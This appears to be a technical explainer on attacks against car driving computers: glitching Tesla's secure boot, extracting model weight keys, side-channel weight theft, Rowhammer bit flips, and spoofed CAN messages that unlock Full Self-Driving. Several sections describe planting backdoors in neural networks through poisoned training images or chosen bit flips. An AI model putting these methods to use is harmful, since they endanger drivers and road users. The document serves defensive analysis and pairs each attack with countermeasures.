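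Kühnapfel and colleagues then repeated the attack on Hardware 4 and described it at RuhrSec, a security conference in Bochum. They had to remove more components from the board, and the chip had a new coprocessor, but they found no new mitigations. Hardware 4 went into cars in 2023, and the group's talk on Hardware 3 came at the end of that year, after Tesla had finished the design, so the lack of new mitigations doesn't show that Tesla ignored the earlier attack. However, the X2 paper had been public since 2021 and dealt with a chip from Tesla's earlier computers. The Hardware 4 slides mention no reply from Tesla.

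Other makers' cars are also vulnerable. Pozzobon (2023) ran unauthorised code on the gateway units of current Volkswagen and BMW cars by using electromagnetic pulses instead of voltage dips, without modifying the hardware.

### How long an attack takes

For the measurement on Hardware 4, Kühnapfel and colleagues installed their own root certificate and counted how often the chip accepted it. It did so 292 times in 60,083 attempts, at 33.38 attempts a second, which makes the whole run half an hour long. The average cost of a success is:

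60,083 ÷ 292 ≈ 206 attempts

206 ÷ 33.38 ≈ 6 seconds

An attacker should succeed within 18 seconds about 95% of the time. The average is based on 292 successes, so chance is unlikely to have distorted it by much more than a tenth. Variation between chips is a bigger uncertainty, because the researchers measured only one and others may be easier or harder to disturb.

If the ROM code made the comparison twice, and each comparison failed independently at the same rate, the attacker would need both errors in the same start. The probability would be (292 ÷ 60,083)², or about 1 in 42,300. Each further check would multiply the average time needed for a successful attack by 206.

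| Checks to defeat in one start | Average attempts | Average time at 33.38 attempts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 6 seconds |
| 2 | 42,300 | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 8.7 million | 3 days |
| 4 | 1.8 billion | 1.7 years |

In practice the gain is probably smaller, because an attacker can tune each dip separately and two similar checks on one chip may well fail under similar conditions. *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, a 2023 paper, describes attacks on four ARM-based chips, two of them with built-in countermeasures against faults. The attackers needed a day on average to produce four consecutive faults. That is far less than 1.7 years, though the times aren't directly comparable because the chips were different from Tesla's.

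Even if the calculation held exactly, an attacker with the board on a bench could easily wait 21 minutes, so repeated checks also need a limit on attempts. If the chip refused to start again after ten failures in a row, an attacker facing two checks would succeed on about one board in 4,200. With only one check, the attacker would succeed on about one board in 21, and someone who kept buying scrapped computers could expect to defeat the check on one of them.

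### Countermeasures and what they cost

A permanent lockout of this sort is awkward in a car because a weak battery or a worn memory chip can also make a start fail, and the owner would then be left with a dead computer. A one-second delay after each failed start would avoid this, and would raise the average time to get past two checks from 21 minutes to about 12 hours. The chip must also record each attempt before it makes the comparison, because otherwise the attacker can cut the power at the first sign of failure and the count never rises. Recording each attempt wears out the chip's permanent memory slightly at every start.

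Voltage and clock sensors reset the chip when its supply voltage or clock leaves the normal range. They take up chip area and must be tuned to catch short dips without restarting the driving computer because of ordinary electrical noise. Bittner and colleagues describe an NVIDIA patent in which circuits on one supply line monitor the voltage on another. They find the idea promising but warn that some dips might still cause errors without triggering the alarm. Chip designers could also move the voltage regulator inside the chip, where an attacker can't easily reach it, though this would not stop electromagnetic pulses.

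Random delays before the comparison make the dip harder to time and add only a little to start-up time. If the comparison could fall at any of 1,000 moments and a dip covered just one of them, the average attack time for a single check on Hardware 4 would rise from 6 seconds to about 1 hour 40 minutes. An attacker may be able to shorten this by watching the chip's power consumption for signs that the comparison is about to begin.

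Redundant checks take up some ROM space and require careful programming. Besides repeating a comparison, programmers can represent "valid" and "invalid" by numbers that differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit can't turn one into the other. They can also keep a running count of completed steps to detect a skipped one. They then have to inspect the compiled code, because the compiler may remove a repeated comparison as redundant. Bittner and colleagues found most of these techniques in leaked source code for an updated version of the X2's predecessor, but not in the X2 itself.

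Car chips often run two cores in step for safety, but this does not reliably stop fault injection, because a dip in a shared power supply can disturb both cores in the same way. Breier and Hou cite tests in which chips of this kind, certified to the highest automotive safety level, were susceptible to such attacks.

Nobody can correct ROM code once the chip is made, so the best time to look for weak comparisons is before then. *InjectV* (2026) presents a simulator that finds the security-relevant points in a program and injects faults there. On small test programs that check a PIN, it was 24 times as efficient as injecting faults at random. A simulator can show that a particular error would defeat the secure boot chain, but not how easily a real voltage dip would cause that error.

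Less can be done for computers already in cars. NVIDIA suggested using tough resin and fixed metal shields to block access to the power supply lines. Bittner and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants to break into only one device could move the chip to their own board.

Several layers of protection together can limit the damage even when one fails. *Happy Little Accidents* (2025), a TROOPERS talk announcement, describes a Mercedes-Benz immobiliser with voltage and clock monitors, a locked debug port and a hardware security module. After a long search, the researchers found a glitch at start-up that briefly opened the port. They obtained fragments of the software, but the immobiliser's normal functions stayed off in that state. This is a much better outcome for the maker than an attacker gaining full control in six seconds, though the announcement's high praise for the unit isn't independent,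 because a Mercedes-Benz engineer was among the speakers.

### How serious the attack is

Voltage glitching is an impractical way to harm a stranger. The attacker needs physical access to the board, and Breier and Hou consider it rarely practical for an outsider to remove a control unit and put it back unnoticed. The effect also ends when the computer restarts. Bittner and colleagues explain that a small implant on the board could repeat the glitch at every start, as commercial implants for the Nintendo Switch already do, but someone would have to install one in each car.

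Owners are a more realistic concern. They have unlimited time and can buy spare boards to practise on, and an owner who disables a safety function endangers other people on the road. Werling and colleagues argue that carmakers encourage attempts to defeat secure boot when they install hardware and then lock it in software.

The weakness also lasts as long as the hardware, and van Gimst gives electric cars a life of 10 to 20 years. In that time the attack can become easier. CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes how this happened with the Tegra X2, the chip from the first Berlin attack. Elise Amber Katze used fault injection to read the boot ROM of a development kit and found a programming error in the chip's USB recovery mode. Her exploit, presented in December 2025, takes over the chip through USB without fault injection. It also works on Tesla's Autopilot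 2 and 2.5, and no update can remove the error.

An attacker who extracts a key that identifies one board can impersonate one car, and the maker can block that car. Extracting a secret common to all boards does more damage because it can affect the other boards too. The X2's ROM appears to hold such keys, which NVIDIA's customers use to encrypt their own secrets before sending them to a factory. The weights that Hardware 4 decrypts are also a shared secret, since cars with the same software use the same weights.

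The industry's usual ratings hide these differences. Breier and Hou examined the three example methods for rating attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for security engineering in cars. Two of them rate any attack that needs physical access as "very low", however well the chip is protected. The third adds up points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment, and its result depends heavily on who is attacking. They found that an electromagnetic attack on a start-up check could receive any of the four possible ratings, from "very low" for the first person to develop it to "high" for someone who repeats the published procedure on their own car. They recommend basing the rating on the person who repeats the attack, which seems right. The Berlin group needed months for Hardware 3, but a car stays on the road long enough that most attackers will be repeating a published procedure.

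### The case for independent access

The Berlin researchers also value their access for crash investigations and privacy checks. In its announcement of the Hardware 3 talk, CCC complains that Tesla's protection keeps camera and sensor recordings from third parties, who must rely on what the company gives them. The researchers had recovered video of a driver behaving irregularly from a Hardware 3 board, according to Keysight. Werling and colleagues add that extracted keys make independent repairs easier.

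Someone who buys a wrecked Tesla could use the same attack to read the previous owner's messages and trace their movements. The attack also weakens the recordings as evidence, because an owner could take full control of the computer and change a file before an investigator arrived.

An error in a chip is a poor basis for public oversight, because it helps thieves as much as investigators and disappears once the maker designs a better chip. A maker could meet most of the researchers' demands without leaving the flaw open, for example by giving owners and accident investigators a supervised way to read the stored data. The researchers have a fair argument as long as makers offer no such access.

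## How are the driving model's weights kept secret and unaltered?

A carmaker can keep its weights secret by leaving them encrypted until they reach the accelerator. It can keep them unaltered by signing the file before sending it out and having the car check the copy in memory while driving. Tesla's Hardware 4 encrypts its weights, but the Berlin researchers found that someone who has defeated secure boot can read the key. Separately, one wrong bit among the billions in memory can be enough to ruin a network.

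### What a thief gains

Training a model is expensive. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) cites an estimate that training large language models such as GPT-4 costs over $100 million. Computing a driving network's weights may cost less, but the maker also has to pay to record and label the driving it learns from.

A rival couldn't just install Tesla's weights in its cars, because Tesla trained them on images from its own cameras in their particular positions, but the weights would still be a useful starting point. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues took image classifiers, kept the layers that a thief might recover, reset the others and retrained the networks. The more layers they kept, the fewer labelled images they needed to match the original's accuracy.

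Someone who has the weights can also design deceptive stickers more easily, because they can calculate how each pixel influences the output. Even partial theft helps. Qaiss and colleagues found that images designed to fool a partly stolen copy fooled the original more often when the copy contained more of the original's layers. Mohammadi and colleagues write that networks can retain parts of their training data, which for a carmaker may come from customers' cameras.

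### How Tesla delivers the weights

Kühnapfel and colleagues reconstructed how the weights reach the accelerator on Hardware 4. The route involves Tesla's servers, the main cores that run Linux, the safety processor (SGK) and the security processor (SSS).

1. The main cores download the weights in encrypted form. One key, the weight encryption key, decrypts them.
2. Tesla's server encrypts that key for the individual board, using the board's public key and a temporary key pair of its own. It signs the result and sends it to the car.
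3. The SGK verifies the signature with a Tesla public key in its own software. With the help of the SSS it calculates a secret that only the board and the server can know, and uses this secret to decrypt the weight key.
4. The weight key is now in the SGK's memory. The two processors encrypt it again with an AES key that belongs to the chip, add an authentication code and save it in flash, so the board presumably doesn't have to ask the server at every start.
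5. When the main cores want to run the network, the SGK loads the encrypted weights into memory reserved for the accelerator. It recovers the weight key with the chip's key and decrypts the weights there. According to the researchers, the decrypted weights never leave that memory.

The main cores only ever handle encrypted weights and an encrypted key, so an intruder who takes over Linux through a software flaw cannot read either. This matters because the main cores run far more software than the other processors and are the most likely to contain such a flaw.

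The weak point is in the third step, where the decrypted weight key sits in the SGK's ordinary memory. An attacker who has glitched the secure boot can run their own program on the SGK and read the key. The chip's root key and AES key seem to be safe from this attack because the chip's cryptographic circuits load them directly into a key slot, a register that software can use but not read. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using key slots wherever possible.

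Even with a key slot for the weight key, an attacker who controls the SGK could order the decryption and then look for a way to read the accelerator's memory. But the attacker would no longer obtain a key that works elsewhere. Tesla probably encrypts each release once and wraps only the small key separately for each car, since encrypting gigabytes separately for millions of cars would be wasteful. If so, the key from one board on a bench decrypts the same release for every car that received it. Changing the key with each release limits the damage only if Tesla also stops sending new keys to boards it suspects.

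### Reading weights from a chip's radiation

A thief may be able to learn the weights without the decryption key. The accelerator has to use the decrypted weights in its calculations, and a chip's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Engineers call such an unintended source of information a side channel.

To compute one output, a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum:

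new sum = old sum + weight × input

When the new sum replaces the old one in a register, the chip emits slightly more radiation if more bits change. An attacker who knows the inputs guesses a weight, predicts how many bits would change for each of thousands of inputs, and compares the predictions with measurements from a probe above the chip. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and with enough measurements the correct one matches best. The attacker can then calculate the new sum and move on to the next weight.

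In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues did this on two Jetson boards, small computers that NVIDIA sells for robots and cameras. On the older Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters in the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier, with up to 20 million measurements and ten days of recording. On the newer Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters in the first layer, with up to 3 million measurements and one day of recording.

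The conditions favoured the attacker because the researchers knew the network's structure, had an identical board to practise on, and filled the network with random weights instead of trained ones. After the recording, each 16-bit weight took about six minutes to calculate. A million weights would take one computer more than eleven years, although an attacker could divide the work among many. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a carmaker cannot do when its customers own the hardware.

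In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) improved the method and used it to attack the Orin Nano's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the calculations in large networks. They modelled the radiation of a whole group of parallel calculations instead of just one and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. On average, they needed no more than 300,000 measurements per weight. They also picked up signals from a desktop graphics card one metre away, through glass, though they describe this part as exploratory.

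Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on BarraCUDA, argue that stealing a complete trained network this way is much harder than these results suggest. They simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten measurements to recover an AES key. Making a working copy of a simple eight-layer network took 5,000 measurements, and an eleven-layer network took 20,000. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 21 layers to extract, 200,000 were not enough.

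Rounding is part of the difficulty. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which of the two the weight produced. The data also become less varied in the deeper layers, where many values are zero, and a weight that is always multiplied by zero never changes the sum.

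Qaiss and colleagues then added noise to match the BarraCUDA measurements. On a network with random weights, and with the correct earlier values supplied at each step, their simulated attack recovered 86% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of the second's. On a trained network, without those values supplied, it recovered 34% of the first layer's weights and under 2% of the second's from 12 million measurements. Most thieves need only an approximate copy, but the attack cannot produce even that for the whole network at this noise level.

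None of these experiments used a car's driving computer. The accelerator in such a computer does far more multiplications at once than a Jetson board, and each one adds noise to the measurement of the others. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) notes that, on current evidence, measuring a highly parallel accelerator's total power consumption or radiation is not an effective way to recover its weights. An attacker would instead have to place a probe over exactly the right part of the chip.

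For Hardware 4, taking the key from the SGK's memory is therefore far easier than measurement. Measurement will matter more once makers close that route, and designers can prepare for it. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), for example, presents a way to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, Google's small accelerator chips.

### What a signature on a model proves

Encryption doesn't show who made the weights. In the scheme Kühnapfel and colleagues describe, Tesla signs the message that contains the weight key, and their slides show no separate signature on the weights. If encryption were the only protection, an attacker with the weight key could change the weights, re-encrypt them with the same key and put them back, and the board would decrypt them as usual. A signature on the weights would prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have the maker's private key.

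Signing a model works like signing a program. The signature should cover more than the weights, because other settings also determine what the network computes. An 8-bit weight, for instance, is a whole number that the accelerator multiplies by a scaling factor shared by a whole layer. Anyone who could double that factor in an unsigned settings file would effectively double every weight in the layer without changing the stored numbers. The signed package also needs rollback protection, as boot software does.

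A valid signature shows that the maker approved the model, but the approved model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular mark. Suppose a supplier of training images adds a few hundred photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, all labelled as speed limits. The network learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, but also to read a yellow square as a speed limit. The maker tests it on thousands of ordinary signs, finds nothing wrong and signs the model. Every car then loads the model, including its backdoor, because the signature is valid.

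Signing the training images as well helps only a little against poisoning. A maker can sign each batch of images on arrival and record which batches went into which model. This would reveal later changes to an image and help trace the culprit after an accident. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend monitoring the dataset's integrity to deal with poisoned training images. But such monitoring can't detect images that were poisoned before they arrived, so someone still has to examine the images and the finished model.

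### One wrong bit

Even a sound, properly signed model can change after the car has loaded it. A bit in working memory occasionally flips by accident, for example when a cosmic ray hits the memory. The effect depends on which bit of a weight flips and how the computer represents that weight.

In the 8-bit format, the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 3 is 00000011. If the top bit flips, the weight becomes 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. If the lowest bit flips instead, the weight becomes 2.

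A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, or 14. The format subtracts 15 to get 2⁻¹ = 0.5. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. One weight that large can outweigh everything else in its layer. A flip in the lowest fraction bit would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, and hardly any network's output would change noticeably.

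The 8-bit format is safer against accidental bit flips. A flip cannot push an 8-bit weight outside the range from −128 to 127, but a flip in the exponent of a 16-bit weight can multiply it by 65,536.

### Flipping bits with software

An attacker can also flip bits deliberately, without touching the hardware, using a technique called Rowhammer. Working memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. The memory normally refreshes every row before any bits flip, but a program that opens the same rows many thousands of times between refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row. The program doesn't need permission to read or write the row it damages.

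Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and switched off its error correction. The memory has a defence that detects rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours, but it seems to track only 16 rows in each section. The researchers overwhelmed it by opening 17 or more, and obtained eight bit flips across the four sections they tested.

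They then placed five image classifiers with 16-bit weights in the memory so that one of these flips would hit a weight. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier classified correctly.

| Network | Before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the lowest fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.66 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.22 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
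| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.88 |

Random guessing among 1,000 categories would score 0.1%, so one flip in the exponent left the networks with no useful ability. Each figure is the worst result from 50 attempts with different weights, which took about half an hour per network. But eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy.

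Hardware 4 also uses GDDR6, but that doesn't by itself make it vulnerable. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100 data-centre card, which uses a different type of memory. Memory chips of the same type vary, and so do their built-in defences. The published GDDR6 attacks described here all used NVIDIA workstation cards, so they don't show whether Rowhammer works on Tesla's board.

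The attacker must also run a program that uses the same memory as the network. In the cloud, where customers share graphics cards, an attacker can sometimes do this just by renting time on one. In a car, the attacker must first break into the driving computer. Rowhammer could then let the intruder get past the barrier around the accelerator's memory, if that memory is part of the board's GDDR6. It probably is, because a large network's weights are unlikely to fit on the chip. If Tesla ever rented out idle cars for computing, it would give strangers the access this attack requires.

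### Choosing which bits to flip

A network that suddenly misclassifies everything is easy to notice, so a more careful attacker would use the bit flips to plant a backdoor. The network would then work normally until its input contains the attacker's mark. The training data and the signed file would both be clean.

*TBT* (2019) introduced this idea. The number of bit flips required has since fallen sharply, as *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. For a small classifier called ResNet-20, TBT required 84 flips and a later method, ProFlip, required 12. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) carried out the first such attack on real hardware in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, flipping at most one bit per 4-kilobyte page of memory. OneFlip (2025) needs a single flip in the entire model.

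Roy and colleagues doubt that these methods work reliably. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from chip to chip, so an attacker may be unable to flip the one bit they want. Hammering also flips other bits nearby, which can spoil the backdoor or the network. Their own method maps the vulnerable cells in the victim's memory, then places parts of the model where all the resulting flips, including the unwanted ones, together create a backdoor. On three DDR4 memory chips and two small networks that sort images into ten categories, the mark produced the attacker's answer close to 90% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%. The attacker needs to know the weights and to examine the particular memory chip at length beforehand.

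Keeping the weights secret therefore also helps protect them from tampering. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still wreck a network by flipping exponent bits at random, but can't easily work out which flips would create a backdoor. In 8-bit models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements, however, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* that hundreds of random flips did no harm, while well-chosen ones reduced the robot's success rate to zero. Models that output a movement directly failed after one to five chosen flips, while those that build up the movement gradually from noise, a method called flow matching, took roughly 100 to 300.

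For driving, the best evidence comes from a simulation of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system by the American company comma.ai. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in openpilot's main network and had the car follow another vehicle in four traffic situations. The car never crashed when the bits were random. It crashed in 80.5% of runs when the researchers chose the bits for their effect on steering or acceleration, and in 85.5% when they also chose when to flip them, such as when the car was already close to the one in front.

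So the choice of bits mattered far more than the timing, and an attacker could take their time making that choice on a desktop computer. The experiment is weaker evidence of how easily someone could do this in a real car, because the researchers changed the weights in software and used an old version of openpilot. They chose two flips because standard error-correcting memory can repair only one, but that limit applies to each small block of memory. If the two bits were in separate blocks, the memory would repair both.

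### Checking the weights while the car drives

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra bits with each block of data, enough to repair one flipped bit or detect two. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and the extra bits take up about 6.5% of the memory. It would have stopped all the flips they caused, and it also deals with most accidental ones.

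Error correction no longer fully stops Rowhammer. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) opened the rows next to their target more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's defence. On four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off, they got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, up to 23,500 times as many as in the earlier attack. These included 387 cases of two flips in one block and two cases of three, which error correction can treat as a single flip and correct wrongly.

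With error correction on, the A6000 detected an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each one disabled the card until someone reset it, so a moving car would have to rely on the second chip or a fallback. Lin and colleagues also took full control of the computer with error correction on, partly because the card kept using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before shutting down. Error correction is still well worth having in a car, but a maker shouldn't treat it as a complete defence against an intruder.

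**Checksums over groups of weights** can catch errors that the memory doesn't detect. The maker divides the weights into groups of, say, 512, adds up each group and stores the sums somewhere safe. Whenever the computer loads a group, it repeats the addition and compares the result with the stored sum. For a billion 8-bit weights, two-byte sums would take up about 4 megabytes, or 0.4% of the space the weights use, and the addition takes little computation. If a sum is wrong, the computer can reload just that group from storage.

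Checking a group of weights by adding them up misses changes that cancel out. In signed 8-bit weights, flipping the top bit of one weight from 0 to 1 lowers it by 128, and flipping another's from 1 to 0 raises it by 128, so the total stays the same. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker who knows which weights are added together could look for such pairs. Multiplying each weight by a secret number before adding makes suitable pairs much harder to find.

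**Periodic re-hashing** leaves no such gap, but it is slow. A computer that can hash 1 gigabyte per second and uses a tenth of that capacity for re-hashing needs 20 seconds to check 2 gigabytes of weights. If it hashes the weights in blocks, it will find a flip after 10 seconds on average, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled almost 280 metres. In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the well-timed flips led to a dangerous situation after 3.6 seconds on average. Checking all the weights every second would require hashing 2 gigabytes per second, which would compete with the network for access to memory. The check also has to run on a processor that the intruder doesn't control, or the intruder can falsely report that the weights are unaltered.

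**Test inputs with known answers** check the calculation as well as the weights. The computer periodically runs a stored image through the network and compares the output with the one the maker recorded. If the network normally processes 30 frames a second, one test image per second uses about 3% of its capacity. It is better to compare the raw numbers than only the final label, since a damaged weight may shift the numbers without changing the label.

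A test image won't reveal all damage to the weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that rounding often erases small errors as they pass through a network, as does a common step that replaces negative values with zero. A wrong weight can therefore leave the test image's output unchanged but still change the output for a different image. A backdoor planted by bit flips is meant not to affect the outputs for ordinary images, so a test image will usually miss it, although a checksum or a hash would catch the changed bits.

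Guarding a small part of the model closely may be enough. In the robot models that Gao and colleagues attacked, the bits that did the most damage when flipped were concentrated in a few layers that generate the movements. Protecting 5.3% of the weights in one model raised the number of flips needed to break it from 3 to 100. A carmaker could check those weights on every frame and the rest more slowly, but it would have to repeat the analysis for each new release. None of these checks would reveal a backdoor introduced during training, because the maker computes the checksums, hashes and expected answers from the model that already contains it.

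## What can be changed in a running car while secure boot stays intact?

An attacker can change the messages that the driving computer acts on, settings that no signature covers, and anything in working memory, including the model's weights. Secure boot doesn't check whether a program has bugs or will later accept false messages. In 2026, Tesla owners in several countries used plug-in devices costing about €500 to send false messages that switched on Full Self-Driving (FSD) where regulators had not approved it.

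### How owners unlocked Full Self-Driving

Tesla installs the same computer in every car and uses software to disable FSD where local authorities don't allow it, as Tom's Hardware explains in *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving*. South Korea allows FSD only in cars built in the United States, which a trade agreement exempts from Korean safety certification. A Model Y built in Shanghai has the necessary hardware but lacks that certification. In August 2026, only 47,458 of the country's 229,311 Teslas could legally use FSD, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode*.

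Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes the devices as small modules that plug into the CAN bus. Without authentication on the bus, the driving computer can't tell the modules' messages apart from messages sent by the car's own control units.

Reports differ on what information the false messages carry. Carscoops writes that they make the car behave as if it were in a place where FSD is allowed. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, Türkiye’de yasa dışı FSD kullanan araçlara gizlice müdahale etti* says they mimic the data showing that the car has FSD, and that the trick works only for owners who have bought the package or subscribed to it. But Segye Ilbo's *중국산 테슬라에 ‘FSD’ 몰래 켰다…80명 무더기 송치* quotes a Korean forum post that promised FSD without payment. Several devices are on sale, and they may well work differently.

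In all these versions, Tesla's programs stay exactly as Tesla signed them but run on a false permission, so secure boot and attestation would both pass. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) reports that some sellers claim unplugging the device returns the car to its original settings, which is consistent with the programs being unchanged.

To protect the permission as carefully as the software, Tesla could sign a short statement that names the car, the function and the countries where it may run, and the driving computer could verify the signature itself. Korea's rule depends on where the car was built, so the computer could enforce it without using the car's location. Tesla already requires a signature on the gateway's list of paid functions, but that doesn't help if the driving computer accepts a later, unsigned message that contradicts the list.

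False messages can also be about the driver. In 2025, Chinese online shops were selling modules for about 700 yuan that supposedly unlocked Tesla's driving functions. Most of them only silenced the warning to hold the steering wheel, according to MGR Online's *เปิดโปงธุรกิจลับ “ปลดล็อกระบบขับขี่อัตโนมัติเทสลา” ในจีน เสี่ยงทั้งชีวิต-หมดสิทธิ์รับประกัน*. One owner said his car's system froze twice within two weeks of fitting one. Silencing the warning is arguably worse than unlocking Full Self-Driving in a country where it isn't enabled, because it removes the check that a human is supervising.

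### What Tesla, the police and the press say

South Korea's transport ministry announced on 31 March 2026 that Tesla Korea had found a software vulnerability and reported it to the government as a cybersecurity threat, according to DigitalToday. Tesla then switched FSD off remotely in cars where it found the devices. In a notice quoted by Teslarati, it told owners that the car had "detected an unauthorized third-party device" and that a software update might restore some functions. In emails quoted by Electrek, Tesla also told owners that they were "100% liable" for any accident and might lose warranty repairs.

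The ministry said attempts fell sharply in April but did not stop, so it asked the police to investigate (The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request from Ministry of Land*). On 27 October the Seoul police said they had identified 80 people and seized 21 devices. Some suspects had bought their devices from Europe or China, and one, an IT worker, had built his own using information from the code-sharing site GitHub. Segye Ilbo reports that the police have passed the cases to prosecutors, so no court has ruled on them yet.

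The police also said they had confirmed safety risks, including that FSD might misjudge road conditions or act against the driver's intentions. Neither Korean newspaper mentions a crash or test as the basis for this statement. The risk is plausible because nobody had certified these cars to drive this way in Korea, but the statement isn't evidence that the devices made FSD drive worse.

The largest claims come from the press. Electrek reported that Tesla permanently banned some Chinese owners from FSD, including people who had paid for it. Teslarati wrote that over 100,000 owners in China had "reportedly" installed such devices, but didn't say who counted them. ThreatCluster's *Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles* instead gives that figure as the number of cars worldwide in which Tesla had switched FSD off.

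The Korean figures cast doubt on the Chinese figure of 100,000 devices. According to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*, a member of parliament counted 85 attempts by 28 April among 180,684 registered Teslas, about one car in 2,100. At that rate, 100,000 devices would imply more than 200 million Teslas, many times the number the company has built. The Korean count is probably too low, because privacy law limits what the authorities can learn about individual cars. Chinese owners may also have been keener on the devices, and the Chinese figure may include older modules that only silence warnings.

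Tesla may have lifted some bans in August, but there is little evidence and nobody has confirmed it. BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), a blog article from a company that sells Tesla accessories, relies on one X post from 28 August and says that Tesla has made no statement. The post came from Whole Mars Catalog, an account that Electrek counts among FSD's most visible promoters. The claim would fit Tesla's notice that some functions might return.

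### Flaws in approved software

Other attackers exploit a mistake in a properly signed program. A common one is the buffer overflow, in which a program reserves space for, say, 64 characters of a device's name and then copies in the name without checking its length. If the name has 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses those characters well can control which instructions the processor runs next. The file in storage is unchanged, so the next secure boot will pass too.

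Pwn2Own Automotive, a yearly contest, pays researchers for flaws of this kind that the makers don't yet know about. It paid $886,250 for 49 flaws in 2025 (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results*, 2025) and $1,047,000 for 76 in 2026 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). These totals also depend on how many teams enter and which products they choose, so the increase doesn't show that cars are becoming less secure.

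Most of the targets at Pwn2Own Automotive were infotainment units and chargers. On the first day of the 2026 contest, the security company Neodyme used a buffer overflow to take full control of an Alpine infotainment unit (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). Contestants also compromised Tesla's infotainment system that day (Help Net Security, *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive*, 2026). A year earlier, two teams took over Tesla's wall charger, one of them through the plug that goes into the car (Security Affairs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day 2*, 2025).

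At a sister contest in Vancouver in 2024, the French company Synacktiv got closer to the driving functions. It broke into a Tesla control unit and gained control of the vehicle's CAN bus, winning $200,000 and a Model 3 (Digitpatrox (2025)). An attacker with that control can send the same kind of message as the €500 devices without plugging anything in.

Secure boot did little to protect Tesla's telematics unit, which handles the car's mobile connection, once it was running. *Technical Advisory* (Plaskett and Hudson, 2025) describes how they gained full control of the unit through a debugging port that Tesla had only partly locked. The unit's status file still listed secure boot as enabled. The attack requires physical access to the unit, and Tesla closed the port in software version 2025.14.

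In July 2025, PCA Cyber Security published four flaws, together called PerfektBlue, in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software that Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda use in infotainment units. An attacker within Bluetooth range can combine the flaws to run programs on the unit, though in some cars only after the driver accepts a pairing request. PCA Cyber Security demonstrated control of the infotainment unit only. Volkswagen replied that steering, brakes and driver assistance run on other control units with their own protection.

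Attackers may not need to be near the car. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 vulnerabilities that the industry reported between 2022 and 2024. According to a summary of the study in the Polish magazine CHIP, the share of vulnerabilities in mobile apps, web services and cloud systems has almost tripled in a decade, and some attackers still get in with unchanged factory passwords. The study counts reported flaws, so part of the shift may come from researchers looking more often at apps, which are easier to obtain than a control unit.

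Even so, the maker's servers are a worrying target because cars carry out their commands. Electrek points out that Tesla can wake a parked car, examine its software and remove a function without the owner's consent. An intruder who took control of these servers could do the same to many cars at once, and every command would look genuine.

| Case | What the attacker controlled | Effect on the driving computer |
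|---|---|---|
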